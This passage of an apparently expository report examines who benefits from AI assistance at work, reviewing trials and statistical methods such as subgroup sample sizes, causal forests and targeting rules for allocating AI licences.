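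These ratings cannot predict gains in advance either, because they come from prompts that people wrote while using the AI. A clear prompt also gets a better reply whether or not its writer was thinking about what the AI knows. Riedl and Weidmann tried to account for this by adjusting for the length, wording and spelling of the prompts, but they state that their data cannot establish cause and effect. Psychologists have tests of theory of mind that don't involve AI, such as judging people's feelings from photographs of their eyes. Researchers could give such a test first, then randomly assign access to the AI and see whether high scorers gain more.

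### Skill at working with AI

*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, the trial with university students mentioned earlier, looked for a broader skill called AI interaction competence, which means writing precise prompts, filtering and checking the replies, and refining the request. The 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineering undergraduates, had three days to learn how large language models work. A randomly chosen group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the others could use anything except a language model. On the final exam, the ChatGPT group averaged 56% and the other group 48%.

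The gain did not differ significantly with students' grades (p = 0.59) or their pre-trial exam score (p = 0.2), but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate effect of either. It was significantly larger for students with more AI interaction competence (p < 0.05). Beginners gained more than advanced students, but only if they had high AI interaction competence. The researchers do not report how large these differences were. Twenty students dropped out of the comparison group and 9 dropped out of the AI group, so the students who took the final exam may have differed between the two groups.

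The paper gives conflicting accounts of how the researchers scored competence. According to its methods section, students rated their own competence in a survey before random assignment. The results section states that the researchers inferred competence from students' behaviour and did not ask them to rate it, but also that students had shown it at the start. The paper describes no test that could have measured it at that point.

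The competence scores probably date from before the trial. Testing whether competent students gained more from ChatGPT required scores for both groups, and the comparison group was not allowed to use a language model during the trial. The survey is the only source of scores that the paper describes. If the scores came from that survey before the trial, competence was known in advance but self-reported, like the AI literacy of the German apprentices. If they came from students' chats during the trial, they have the same weakness as the theory of mind ratings.

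Students who preferred studying with language models tended to be more competent at using them, but the correlation was only 0.26. An employer who gives licences to the people who ask for them would therefore miss some skilled users.

Guidance may also change how well competence predicts the gain. Some beginners in the ChatGPT group received a concept map of the main topics and the order in which to study them. They averaged 45% on the exam, compared with 38% for beginners with ChatGPT alone, and their scores varied less (a standard deviation of 14 points, compared with 22). The map seemed to help the least competent students most. Both the higher average and this pattern are only weakly significant (p between 0.05 and 0.10). An extra hour of study a day made no difference. If the map's effect is real, competence should matter less in firms that give staff clear instructions along with the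 tool. The researchers recommend that firms train staff in working with AI for 60 to 90 minutes, but the trial did not test such training.

### A questionnaire about checking AI output

A trait that people can report in a few minutes would be the easiest to measure beforehand. Lau, Low and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, developed a 13-item questionnaire through six studies with 1,341 people. The questions cover how people check AI output, how motivated they are to learn how AI works, and how much they think about the consequences of relying on it.

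In the sixth study, 191 people filled in the questionnaire and judged 12 statements that a chatbot running on GPT-4o showed them. Half of the statements were false. Some came with a link to relevant evidence, while others had an irrelevant link, a broken link or no link. People's accuracy was 6.9 percentage points higher for each extra point on the questionnaire's scale. The score explained about 6% of the variation in accuracy.

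The link was strongest for statements without useful evidence, where the score explained 8% of the variation, and was not significant for statements with useful evidence. Lau and colleagues take this as a sign that high scorers look for evidence elsewhere. High scorers may also have already known more of the answers.

The study doesn't show who gains from AI, because everyone had the chatbot. If high scorers get 70% right with a chatbot and low scorers get 60%, both groups might do just as well without it. The task also measured how well people caught false statements, not how much the AI helped them with their own work. The questionnaire may therefore measure checking ability, which matters in the model of Huang and colleagues. To test whether it predicts the gain from AI, a trial would have to compare high scorers with and without AI.

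People's scores also changed over time, with a correlation of 0.70 between scores one week apart and 0.65 between scores two weeks apart. This limits how well a single score can forecast anything months later. People who tend to present themselves favourably did not score higher, though they might if a licence depended on the score.

### Traits that could serve as advance predictors

None of these traits has yet been fully shown to predict gains in advance, because none of the four studies developed a prediction rule on one group of people and then tested it on another. Unaided ability at the task and calibration come closest. Researchers can measure both without showing anyone an AI, and in the face experiment they linked both to gains from a randomly assigned tool. AI interaction competence may also come close, but only if it was measured in the survey before the trial. The critical-thinking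 score is available beforehand but has no demonstrated link to the gain, and the theory of mind ratings are available only afterward.

Calibration may add little to a rule that already selects people by ability. By a rough calculation from Caplin and colleagues' estimates, giving AI to the half of people with the lowest unaided accuracy would add about 1.3 percentage points to the average gain per person, compared with choosing people at random. Choosing that half by accuracy and calibration together would add about 1.6 points. The improvement is small because people with low ability should gain more from AI but also tend to be poorly calibrated, which reduces their gain. The calculation assumes that scores follow a bell curve, and it probably overstates the benefit of both rules because it evaluates them on the same people the estimates came from.

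The data for a better test already exist. Caplin and colleagues recruited their participants in two sessions, of 376 and 356 people, and the *Management Science* version of their paper, *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, comes with data files. Researchers could build a rule from the first session, using only the twenty faces that everyone judged before the AI appeared, and check whether it identifies the people who gained most in the second. Twenty faces would give a noisy measure of each person, so if the rule failed, a longer test might still work. The rule would also need testing on other kinds of work, since low ability predicted larger gains in judging faces but larger losses among the Kenyan firms.

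## Statistical methods for finding who benefits, and how far to trust them

Researchers tested calibration, unaided ability and skill with a chatbot because they expected these traits to matter. Most trials also record many other characteristics, such as age, education and years in the job, and any of these might help identify who gains most. Researchers can compare groups on one characteristic at a time or use software to search through all of them. Both approaches need far more people than measuring the average gain, and both can produce patterns that are due to chance.

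### Sample sizes for subgroup comparisons

The standard error of an estimate is the typical size of its chance error, and the 95% margin of error is about twice that. Suppose a trial gives AI to half of its n participants, and people's outcomes have a standard deviation of σ. The average of n/2 outcomes has a variance of 2σ²/n. The estimated average effect is the difference between the two groups' averages, so its variance is 4σ²/n and its standard error is 2σ/√n.

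If we split the participants into two equal groups, such as novices and experts, each group has half as many people, so the variance of its estimated effect is 8σ²/n. The difference between the two estimates has a variance of 16σ²/n and a standard error of 4σ/√n, twice that of the average effect.

The gap in benefit between two equal-sized groups has twice the standard error of the average effect. If the gap is also half as large as the average effect, the ratio of the gap to its standard error is a quarter as large. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so detecting the gap takes 16 times as many people. A trial of 640 people has an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.22 standard deviations, but a trial would need 10,240 people to have the same chance of detecting a gap of 0.11.

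The Kenyan trial had 640 firms, so we can compare these formulas with the standard errors that Otis and colleagues reported in 2024:

| Standard error, in standard deviations | Average effect | Gap between strong and weak firms |
|---|---|---|
| From the formulas | 0.079 | 0.158 |
| Reported, before adjusting for baseline characteristics | 0.072 | 0.145 |
| Reported, after adjusting | 0.054 | 0.105 |

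The standard error of the gap is about twice that of the average in every row. Adjusting for what the researchers knew about each firm beforehand, especially its earlier profits and revenue, cut the variance of the gap by almost half, about as much as nearly doubling the number of firms would. Most trials gain less from this adjustment. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2026) cites a median cut of about 25% in eight large social science experiments. In 50 biomedical trials, the median was 13% for continuous outcomes, and machine learning did no better than simple regression.

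The formulas assume that outcomes vary equally in both groups, but outcomes varied far more among strong Kenyan firms than among weak ones. After adjustment, the standard error was 0.032 for the effect on weak firms and 0.101 for the effect on strong firms. This is why the estimated loss of 0.09 among weak firms was statistically significant and the estimated gain of 0.18 among strong firms was not.

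With a standard error of 0.105, a gap must reach about 0.21 to be significant. If the true gap were 0.15, a trial like this would find a significant one only about 30% of the time, and nearly all the significant estimates would be at least 40% too large. The Kenyan estimate also depended on the treatment of extreme values. The gap was 0.26 with the top 1% of values capped and 0.23 with the top 5% capped. On a scale similar to a logarithm, it was 0.12 to 0.14 and no longer significant. Otis and colleagues argue that this scale is unsuitable because it gives too much weight to profits and revenues near zero.

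### Many comparisons and movable cut-offs

Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, found that 76 of the 189 trials they reviewed from leading economics journals since 2006 compared subgroups. If a researcher makes 20 independent comparisons and there are no real differences, the chance that at least one is statistically significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

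Researchers can correct for this in two main ways. They can limit the chance of even one false finding, most simply by multiplying each p-value by the number of comparisons, or they can limit the expected share of false findings among all findings. Otis and colleagues took the second approach for their three comparisons in Kenya. The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies each by three and divides it by its position in that order. The smallest, 0.01 for starting performance, becomes 0.01 × 3 ÷ 1 = 0.03, and the next, 0.24 for gender, becomes 0.24 × 3 ÷ 2 = 0.36.

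Registering comparisons in advance doesn't replace this correction. Imai (2026) points out in *Evaluating AI and Machine Learning Algorithms for Causal Inference* that registration shows what researchers planned, but 20 registered comparisons can produce a false finding as easily as 20 unregistered ones.

Choosing a cut-off after seeing the data is also a form of multiple testing, because the chosen cut-off is the best of many. In Imai's simulations, a program ranked people by predicted gain and picked whichever top share seemed to gain most. Ordinary confidence limits, which assume that researchers fixed the share beforehand, were correct in 84% of simulated trials with 100 people and only 72% of those with 2,500. Wider limits that hold for every possible share at once were correct about 95% of the time at both sample sizes.

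Imai also applied the wider limits to a trial of oestrogen in 252 men with late-stage prostate cancer, where the treatment shortened survival by an estimated 0.3 months on average. One prediction method picked 19% of patients as exceptional responders, with an estimated gain of 27 months and a lower limit of 4.5. Another picked 91%, with an estimated gain of 1.4 months and a lower limit below zero. Imai used 60% of the patients for this evaluation, so the 19% is only about 28 men.

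### Groups based on predicted performance

If a trial doesn't test how well people work without AI, researchers can use the comparison group to model how output relates to age, education or experience, then use the model to predict everyone's output without AI. They sort people by predicted output and compare those with and without AI at each level. Abadie, Chingos and West examine this method, called endogenous stratification, in a 2017 paper.

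The method goes wrong if the model predicts scores for the same comparison group it learned from. Suppose everyone's true score is 50 with or without AI, and luck moves each score up or down by 10. In the extreme case, the model uses so many characteristics that it reproduces the comparison group's scores exactly. It then predicts 40 for the unlucky people in that group and 60 for the lucky ones. Its predictions for the AI group don't depend on that group's luck, because it learned only from the comparison group.

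| | Low prediction | High prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, comparison group | 40 | 60 |
| Average score, AI group | 50 | 50 |
| Apparent effect of AI | +10 | −10 |

When researchers group people by their predicted performance without AI, AI can seem to help weak people and harm strong ones even if it has no effect. This can happen when the prediction model is fitted to the same control group used to estimate the effects, because each control participant's luck enters their own prediction. Usually only part of that luck does, but the bias can still matter. In an ordinary regression fitted to 100 people with 20 characteristics, the average share is one-fifth. To avoid the bias, researchers can predict each control participant's score from a model fitted without that person, or fit the model to part of the control group and estimate effects using the rest. This precaution is particularly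 important in AI trials because the bias imitates a common finding in them, that weaker workers gain most.

### Causal forests

A causal forest is a machine-learning method that predicts each person's treatment effect from their characteristics. It consists of many causal trees, each of which divides people into small groups through a series of yes-or-no questions. According to *Precision Mental Health* (2025), a study of treatments for depression, the software chooses each question to make the difference in treatment effects between the resulting groups as large as possible.

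Suppose half of a call centre's agents get an AI assistant that helps them solve an average of three more problems a day. The software uses half of the data to compare possible questions:

| Question | Gain if yes | Gain if no | Gap | Gap in the other half of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than a year in the job? | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Under 30? | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Works nights? | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 |

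The causal tree splits on time in the job, then searches for further splits within each of the two groups. If night staff solve far fewer problems than day staff, an ordinary prediction tree might split on shift. That split would not help a causal tree, because both shifts gain equally from AI assistance.

The last column shows why researchers use separate data to estimate the effects. The winning question had the largest gap partly through luck, so its gap is smaller in data not used to choose it. Statisticians call this use of separate data honesty. *Leveraging machine learning to estimate individualized treatment effects in cluster-randomized trials* (2026) notes that it reduces bias and makes valid confidence intervals possible in large samples. However, it leaves less data for each step, and *Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025) examines when it helps and when it hurts.

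A single tree can change a lot if a few people leave the sample. Researchers therefore grow a forest of hundreds or thousands of trees, each on a random subset of people, and average their predictions. To predict the effect for someone in the trial, they use only the trees grown without that person. *Evaluating the Impact of Rhode Island's Self-Sustaining Reemployment Services and Eligibility Assessment* (2026) did this in a trial with about 23,500 people claiming unemployment benefits. The researchers grew a separate forest for each week's entrants and averaged the forests' predictions for each person. In the forest for a person's own week, they used only the trees grown without that person.

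Wager and Athey, who developed causal forests, showed in 2018 how to calculate confidence intervals for their predictions. Each interval is for the average effect among people with the same characteristics. One person's own effect can fall outside it, and more data would only make the average more precise. If someone picks out the largest of a thousand predictions, its interval is also too narrow, because that prediction is probably large partly through luck.

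Chernozhukov and colleagues add that the mathematical guarantee for these intervals holds only with very few characteristics, while trials often record dozens. The required sample grows quickly with each added characteristic. If all we know is that the effect changes smoothly with d characteristics, halving the prediction error in the worst case takes at least 2^(d+2) times as many people. That is 8 times as many for one characteristic, 16 for two and 4,096 for ten. Fewer people are needed if only a few characteristics matter, but researchers can't confirm this from the data.

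### Checking predictions against the other half of a trial

Prediction software will rank people by expected gain even when nobody gains anything. Chernozhukov and colleagues simulated a trial of 1,000 people in which the treatment had no effect on anyone, and an ordinary random forest still predicted effects that varied from person to person. Their test for telling such predictions from useful ones works with any prediction method.

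First, researchers randomly divide the participants into two parts. On one part, they train a model that produces two predictions for a person with characteristics Z, their outcome without the treatment, B(Z), and their treatment effect, S(Z). They then apply the model to the other part and fit the regression

Y = a + bB + cS + β₁(D − p) + β₂(D − p)(S − S̄) + error.

Y is the person's outcome, D is 1 if they got the treatment and 0 if not, p is the chance of getting it, and S̄ is the average predicted effect. Including B removes some of the noise. β₁ estimates the average effect. β₂ estimates how much the true effect rises, on average, for each extra point of predicted effect. (This version assumes everyone had the same chance of treatment.)

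Suppose an AI tool saves people 2 hours a week on average, and the model's average prediction is also 2, but it predicts 5 for one person. If β₂ is 1, the prediction is right on average for people like this one. If β₂ is 0.4, the best estimate is 2 + 0.4 × 3, or 3.2 hours. If β₂ is 0, the predictions are useless and the best estimate for everyone is 2. A β₂ clearly above zero means effects differ and the model predicts some of the difference. A β₂ near zero could mean that everyone gains equally, or that the model uses the wrong characteristics.

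Next, the researchers sort people in the second part by predicted effect, usually into fifths, and measure the actual effect in each fifth by comparing treated and untreated people. They also compare the characteristics of the highest and lowest fifths.

The results depend on how people are split, so researchers repeat the process with many random splits and report the median of each result. Strictly, median p-values may need doubling to be safe, but Chernozhukov and colleagues advise against it because the undoubled values were already conservative in their simulations.

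They applied the test to a trial in Haryana, India, of small incentives for vaccinating children, text message reminders and the use of local people to spread the word. The analysis used only 103 of the trial's 2,360 villages, 25 of which got the full package. The median β₂ over 250 splits was 1.05, with a margin of error from 0.83 to 1.26, so the predictions were about the right size. On average, the package led to 2.8 more measles vaccinations per village each month. It led to 13.2 more in the fifth of villages with the highest predicted effects and 8.0 fewer in the lowest fifth, a gap of about 21.6. The villages that gained most had started with lower vaccination rates. In surveys before the trial, 13% of children in the highest fifth had received the measles vaccine by 15 months, compared with 24% in the lowest.

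If each part held half of the villages, effects were measured in only about 12 treated villages, or two or three per fifth. The overall pattern is therefore more reliable than the figure for any one fifth.

A trial of a job programme shows how much the sorting can depend on the way researchers split the data. Imai reanalysed an American programme that guaranteed disadvantaged workers a job for 9 to 18 months, using data on 722 people. He trained a causal forest on two-thirds of them and tested it on the rest. He then rotated the thirds so that everyone served in the test once. The table gives the estimated effect on yearly earnings, in thousands of dollars:

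| Fifth by predicted gain | One split | Rotating thirds |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 3.4 | −3.7 |
| Second | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Middle | −0.9 | 5.3 |
| Fourth | −1.9 | −2.6 |
| Highest | 7.2 | 4.6 |

The highest fifth gained several thousand dollars both times, but the estimate for the lowest fifth changed from a gain to a loss. A test for differences in the effects was significant only with the rotating thirds. The two other prediction methods Imai tried showed no significant differences either time.

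### Ranking curves

An employer with a limited number of licences needs to know whether the people ranked highest gain more than the rest, even if the predicted amounts are wrong. Yadlowsky and colleagues measure this by subtracting the average effect among everyone from the average effect among the top-ranked people. They calculate this difference for every share of people, from the top few to the whole sample, which produces a curve.

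Offering the tool to the four invented workers introduced at the start saves Ana 4 hours, Carla 1, and Ben and Dev none, an average of 1.25. Without AI, Ana is the slowest, followed by Ben, Carla and Dev.

| Licences | Average saving, slowest first | Minus 1.25 | Average saving, fastest first | Minus 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.75 | 0 | −1.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | −0.75 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 0.42 | 0.33 | −0.92 |
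| 4 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 | 0 |

The area under the curve summarises the ranking. Here it is the average of the differences, which is 0.98 for slowest first and −0.73 for fastest first. It gives a lot of weight to the first few people. A related measure, the Qini coefficient, multiplies each difference by the share of people who get a licence, so it is better suited to tools that benefit many people moderately than to tools that benefit a few people a lot.

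In a real trial, nobody knows how much the tool saved each person, so researchers estimate the effect within each top share of the ranking by comparing people with and without the tool. The smallest top shares contain few people, so the start of the curve is very noisy. Researchers therefore divide the area by its standard error, and a ratio above about 2 is evidence that the ranking is better than chance.

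That ratio can depend on choices that have little to do with the people in the trial. *Agent Verifiers in Counterfactual Analysis* (2026), a pilot study, ranked participants in a Ugandan youth programme using causal forests with 1,000 trees, which relied partly on background documents AI agents collected about each place. For one outcome, hours of training, the ratio ranged from −0.65 to 2.81 depending on how the researchers processed the documents and which measure they used. Reporting only the highest ratio would make the ranking look reliable.

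Imai uses a similar curve that shows the average outcome as the share of people treated rises. He applied it to data on 1,911 pupils from an American trial in which some children started school in smaller classes. Small classes raised writing scores by 3.7 points on average, but none of the three methods he tried ranked pupils significantly better than chance across all possible shares.

He also compared nine rules for assigning small-class places, one for each combination of method and school subject, with assigning the same number of places at random. Two rules, both from the causal forest, did significantly better, but only the maths rule would pass a simple correction for multiple testing. It raised scores by 2.3 points more than random assignment.

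### Predictions tested on new data

A more demanding test uses people who joined later or live elsewhere. Knittel and Stolper (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Target Treatment*, did this with 902,581 households in New England. In 15 waves between 2014 and 2017, an electricity company had sent randomly chosen households reports comparing their consumption with their neighbours'. The reports cut consumption by an average of 9 kilowatt hours a month, about 1%. A causal forest predicted that some households would save 1 kilowatt hour and others as many as 33.

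Knittel and Stolper then tested the rule of sending reports only to households whose predicted benefit exceeded the cost. In one test, they trained the forest on some households and evaluated it on others from the same waves. In another, they trained it on earlier waves and evaluated it on different households in later waves. Both times, the rule produced three to five times the net benefit of the company's actual mailings.

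The forest also did better than five other models, though the difference was not always statistically significant. One of the models that came closest used only each household's earlier electricity consumption. In the later waves, the more complicated regression models did clearly worse than the forest. This suggests that when one characteristic known in advance strongly predicts the gain, a simple rule may do almost as well as machine learning and be less likely to fail with new people. In AI trials, that characteristic might be baseline skill or time in the job.

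Results from early sites can mislead even about the average effect. Knittel and Stolper cite a 2015 study by Allcott of the same kind of energy report, in which predictions based on the first ten trials significantly overstated the effect in the next hundred because the first sites were unusual. Firms that volunteer for the first trials of an AI tool may be unusual too.

In France, Crépon, Frot and Gaillac (2026), in *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases*, trained models on surveys from before 2023 to predict which unemployed people were too pessimistic about finding work, and so what kind of help they needed. They then applied the predictions to 52,465 other job seekers in a randomised trial. Messages encouraging pessimists to search harder and aim for better pay increased their search time by 0.9 hours a week and raised the lowest wage they would accept by 1.9%. Among pessimists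 who had been searching little, the chance of finding work rose by 2.9 percentage points.

The same trial shows why predicting someone's type is different from predicting how much they will gain. Some job seekers got suggestions of other occupations. People with realistic or optimistic beliefs, whom the suggestions seemed to suit better, applied for more jobs but were no more likely to find work. Pessimists mostly ignored the suggested occupations, yet their chances of finding work improved. Sending the suggestions only to people who seemed likely to follow them would have missed the people who benefited.

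Predictions of who benefits have done worse in medicine. In *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects*, they failed even for patients from the same trial whose data had been held back for testing. People who know the participants can also predict better than software. In a 2022 study by Hussam, Rigol and Roth, cited by Chernozhukov and colleagues, villagers were better than machine-learning tools at predicting who would earn most from extra capital.

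### Use in trials of AI assistance

Few trials of AI assistance have used these methods. The clearest example is the 2024 version of the Kenyan study, in which Otis and colleagues ran the test of Chernozhukov and colleagues with 200 splits of the data. They first used starting performance, gender and earlier ChatGPT use as predictors, then a longer list that included the owner's age, education and personality scores and the firm's sector and location. Both times, β₂ was clearly above zero, which suggests that the adviser's effect varied and that the models predicted some of the variation.

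They also split the firms into halves by predicted effect. The adviser lowered performance by 0.27 standard deviations in the lower half and raised it by 0.35 in the upper half. The share of strong firms was 34 percentage points higher in the upper half, while the shares of women and earlier ChatGPT users were about the same in both.

Whether firms started out strong or weak can explain little of the 0.62 gap between these halves. The share of strong firms differs by 34 percentage points between the halves, and the gap between strong and weak firms is 0.27, so this difference alone would produce a gap of only about 0.34 × 0.27, or 0.09. The rest must come from other characteristics, a relationship with starting performance that the strong/weak split misses, or a flaw in the test.

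Otis and colleagues may have split the data in a flawed way. Each owner answered up to four surveys after the trial began, and they do not state whether they kept all of a firm's surveys in the same part. If they didn't, a model could have trained on two of a firm's surveys and been tested on the other two. A firm that happened to do well while it had the adviser would then appear to benefit a lot in both parts, and the test could find differences even if the adviser had the same effect on everyone. Splitting by firm would avoid this, but each half would have only 320 firms. Even after adjusting for baseline data, a single split of that size could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.4 or more.

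The online appendix of the published version has no section on this analysis. The conclusion that weak firms did worse does not depend on the analysis, because the researchers had registered that comparison in advance. A test with 200 splits trains 200 different models, so it shows how well the method tends to predict but does not give an aid agency a single rule to apply to new firms.

Yu and colleagues tested predictions on radiologists whose data had not been used to make them, but the predictions failed. There is no known trial of AI assistance in which researchers predicted individual gains for one group of people and then confirmed the predictions in a separate group.

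Some of the larger workplace trials could support such a test. Alibaba's trial included 5,940 agents, so researchers could build a rule on half and test it on the other 2,970. The estimated difference in gains between agents with high and low predicted gains would have a standard error of about 0.07 standard deviations, small enough to detect a difference of about 0.2. Testing the rule on agents hired a year later would be better, because it would also show whether the rule still works after the staff and the AI model change.

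## Choosing who gets the tool

To decide who should get an AI tool, an employer needs to know both how much each person is likely to gain and what the tool costs, including the time people spend learning to use it and checking its work. Leaving someone out saves money only if their expected gain is below that cost. Even a correct ranking of who gains most doesn't help the employer choose if the people at the bottom would still gain more than the tool costs.

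### The arithmetic of a targeting rule

Suppose a firm has 1,000 workers, and an AI tool would be worth $1,000 a year to the firm for each of them on average. The gains vary, with a standard deviation of $800. The firm also has a test whose scores have a correlation of 0.3 with the true gains, so they account for 9% of the variation. If scores and gains together follow a bell curve (a joint normal distribution), a worker who scores z standard deviations above the average has an expected gain of

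$1,000 + 0.3 × $800 × z.

The lower half of a bell curve is on average 0.8 standard deviations below the middle. The half of the workers whom the test predicts to gain least therefore still gain about $808 each, and the other half gain about $1,192. The table shows what the firm earns after paying for the tool, depending on how well the test predicts the gains:

| Cost per worker | Everyone gets it | Better half, correlation 0 | Better half, correlation 0.3 | Better half, correlation 1 |
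|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | $700,000 | $350,000 | $446,000 | $669,000 |
| $900 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $146,000 | $369,000 |

If the tool costs $300 per worker, everyone should get it, because even the lower half identified by a perfect test would gain about $362 each. At $900, which might include training and checking, the half with lower predicted gains would gain only $808 each, so serving only the better half earns $46,000 more than serving everyone. Serving the roughly 660 workers with predicted gains above $900 would earn slightly more, about $154,000 in total. But if the test takes more than about $46 of each worker's time, it uses up the advantage of serving only the better half.

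If the correlation between predicted and actual gains is 0, the workers with higher and lower predicted gains both gain $1,000 on average, so giving the tool to half of the workers earns half as much as giving it to everyone. If the tool costs $900 per worker, the correlation has to reach about 0.16 before giving it only to the half with higher predicted gains earns as much as giving it to everyone. No trial of AI assistance has yet shown that a predictor reaches that level among new people.

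The bell curve is an assumption, and real gains may be much more lopsided. *What is Generative AI Worth?* estimates how much American adults would want to be paid to give up AI chatbots for a month. In March 2026 the mean was $124.50, but the median was only $11.40. These figures measure value to consumers, but gains at work could be similarly lopsided. Suppose nine in ten workers gain $733 and one in ten gains $3,400, which gives the same average and standard deviation as before. At a cost of $300 each, everyone should still get the tool. At $900, only the 100 workers who gain $3,400 should get it, and a firm that gave it to the half who gain most would lose money on at least 400 people.

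A prediction can be inaccurate and still lead to the right decision. *Causal Post-Processing of Predictive Models* (Fernández-Loría, Hou and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between estimating the size of each person's gain, ranking people by gain, and sorting them into those above and below a threshold. Suppose the tool costs $900 and two workers would gain $1,000 and $800 from it. If a model predicted gains of $1,500 and $300, it would be off by $500 each time, but only the first worker would get the tool, which is the right decision. If it predicted $880 and $920, it would be off by only $120 each time, but the tool would go to the second worker instead.

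*A Comparison of Methods for Treatment Assignment* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and colleagues, 2023) compares ways to choose which playlist-making algorithm each Spotify listener should get. Models that learned to pick the best algorithm directly did better than models that learned to predict listening or the effect on listening, even with over half a billion assignments to learn from.

### The student-aid experiment

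Two trials of reminders to students show how much the choice of rule can matter. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2024) analysed the trials, which included over 53,000 community college students at the City University of New York. Randomly chosen students got texts and emails reminding them to renew their federal financial aid applications before a June deadline. The reminders raised the share who renewed in time from 37% to 43% in 2017 and from 38% to 50% in 2018.

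Using the 2017 data, the researchers asked how much of the total gain would remain if only half of the students got reminders. They ranked each student with models trained on other students.

| Who gets the reminders | Share of the total gain | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| A random half | 50% | |
| The half least likely to renew without one | under a third | |
| The half with the largest gains predicted by a causal forest | 68% | 60% to 77% |
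| The half with the largest gains predicted by a mixed model | about 75% | 67% to 84% |

Sending reminders to the students who seemed to need them most worked worse than choosing students at random. Giving priority to the students most likely to renew worked much better, and it beat the causal forest when a large share of students got reminders.

The mixed model did best. It first predicts each student's chance of renewing without a reminder, which is fairly easy, and then assumes that a reminder multiplies everyone's odds of renewing by the same factor. If that factor were 1.5, a student with a 5% chance would rise to 7%, one with a 50% chance to 60%, and one with a 90% chance to 93%. The model therefore ranks students with middling chances first and those with the lowest chances last. Its margin of error overlaps with the causal forest's, so its lead is less certain than the failure of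 the "least likely first" rule.

A simple model has an advantage when data are scarce. When gains varied little, the causal forest did worse relative to the simple model in simulations with 11,096 students than in simulations with 22,192. Most workplace trials of AI have had fewer than 11,096 participants. The choice of rule mattered little for the college. Reminders were cheap and there was no sign that they put anyone off, so it could send them to everyone.

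### The weakest, the strongest and those who gain most

The records of past performance that employers already have only help to predict how someone would do without the tool, and the gain also depends on how they would do with it. Giving the tool to the weakest workers first may therefore not produce the largest gains. Someone who does badly alone has more room to improve, but may not be able to use the help. Athey and colleagues suggest that students who were unlikely to renew their financial aid were also hard to persuade, and that a weak nudge works best on people who are already close to acting.

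Without a trial of the tool in question, an employer can't know whether to give it to the strongest or the weakest users. Choosing the strongest would have worked better for the reminders, but at the American support company the best agents gained nothing. Choosing the weakest would have worked there but done harm among the Kenyan firms.

Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, compared two rules for choosing whom to help, "worst-off first" and "largest predicted gain first". They used data from five randomised trials of grants to poor families in India, an American job programme, liquorice for sore throats after surgery, acupuncture for headaches, and small school classes. In most of the trials, people who would have done worse without help seemed to gain more, but the estimates were imprecise. "Worst-off first"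 tended to beat random choice, though never by a clear margin. Ranking by predicted gain was clearly better than "worst-off first" only in the trial of small classes. In the others, the data were too limited to predict gains well.

To see how much accurate predictions would help, Sharma and Wilder let the ranking use people's actual results, which no employer could know in advance. Ranking by gain then performed best in all five trials. This probably overstates its advantage, because someone in the treated group who was just lucky looks like someone who gained a lot. But it suggests that the main obstacle to ranking by gain is poor prediction.

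### Letting people choose for themselves

*The Directions of Technical Change* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that the same tool can be valuable for one combination of worker and job and irrelevant for another, depending on what limits the worker's output. Workers know things about their jobs that a test can't measure, and a firm could use that knowledge by giving licences to anyone who asks. It could also charge each team's budget $900 per licence, so that teams buy one only for people they expect to gain more than that.

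Letting people decide for themselves whether to use AI works only if they can forecast their gains, and they do this badly on small tasks. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, ran three studies with 2,691 people on 24 short tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming five Olympic medallists. People expected a chatbot to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved only 7.5 seconds, which could be due to chance. On the easier tasks it made them about 10 seconds slower, partly because typing a prompt took time. When people could choose, they used AI on 38% of the easier tasks, almost twice the 20% that a separate group predicted for themselves.

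Experience did not correct the mistake. Yu and colleagues had a random group use AI for their first two tasks. That group then chose it for 44.5% of later easy tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who had started without it, and they were more likely to think that AI was faster. However, people in one of the studies also reported less mental effort with AI, so some may have chosen it to save effort rather than time. The tasks took under five minutes, and people may judge better on work they do every day. METR's developers, for example, were wrong about their average gain but had some idea of which tasks AI would help with.

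People may also turn down help that would benefit them. In an experiment in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), concern about their image made people use AI recommendations less, and their performance fell. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, skilled students who preferred not to study with AI often attended optional lectures or liked learning with other students.

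Letting people choose whether to use a tool also makes it hard to learn who gains from it. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people in a negotiation game could use AI help or ignore it. Stronger bargainers seem to have declined when the AI offered to negotiate for them. An employer who looks only at volunteers' results may therefore learn little about how the rest of the staff would do with the tool.

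### Short pilots

An employer could give everyone the tool for a trial period, measure each worker's gain instead of predicting it, and keep the licences that are worth their cost. The employer could randomly choose which weeks each worker has the tool, so that a busy month or a run of easy tasks isn't mistaken for a gain.

If the pilot is short, however, each person's measured gain is mostly noise. Suppose the pilot measures each worker's yearly gain with a chance error of $2,400, three times the spread of the true gains in the example above. The measured gains would correlate at 0.32 with the true gains, hardly better than the test, and only a tenth of their variation would reflect true differences between workers. If a worker seemed to gain only $200, the best estimate of their true gain would be $1,000 − 0.1 × $800 = $920. That exceeds the tool's $900 cost, so they should keep it, but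 an employer who treated the $200 as the true gain would withdraw it.

A pilot nine times as long would reduce the error to about $800 and raise the correlation to 0.71. Giving the tool to the half with the larger measured gains would then earn about $276,000, compared with $146,000 if the test were used to choose.

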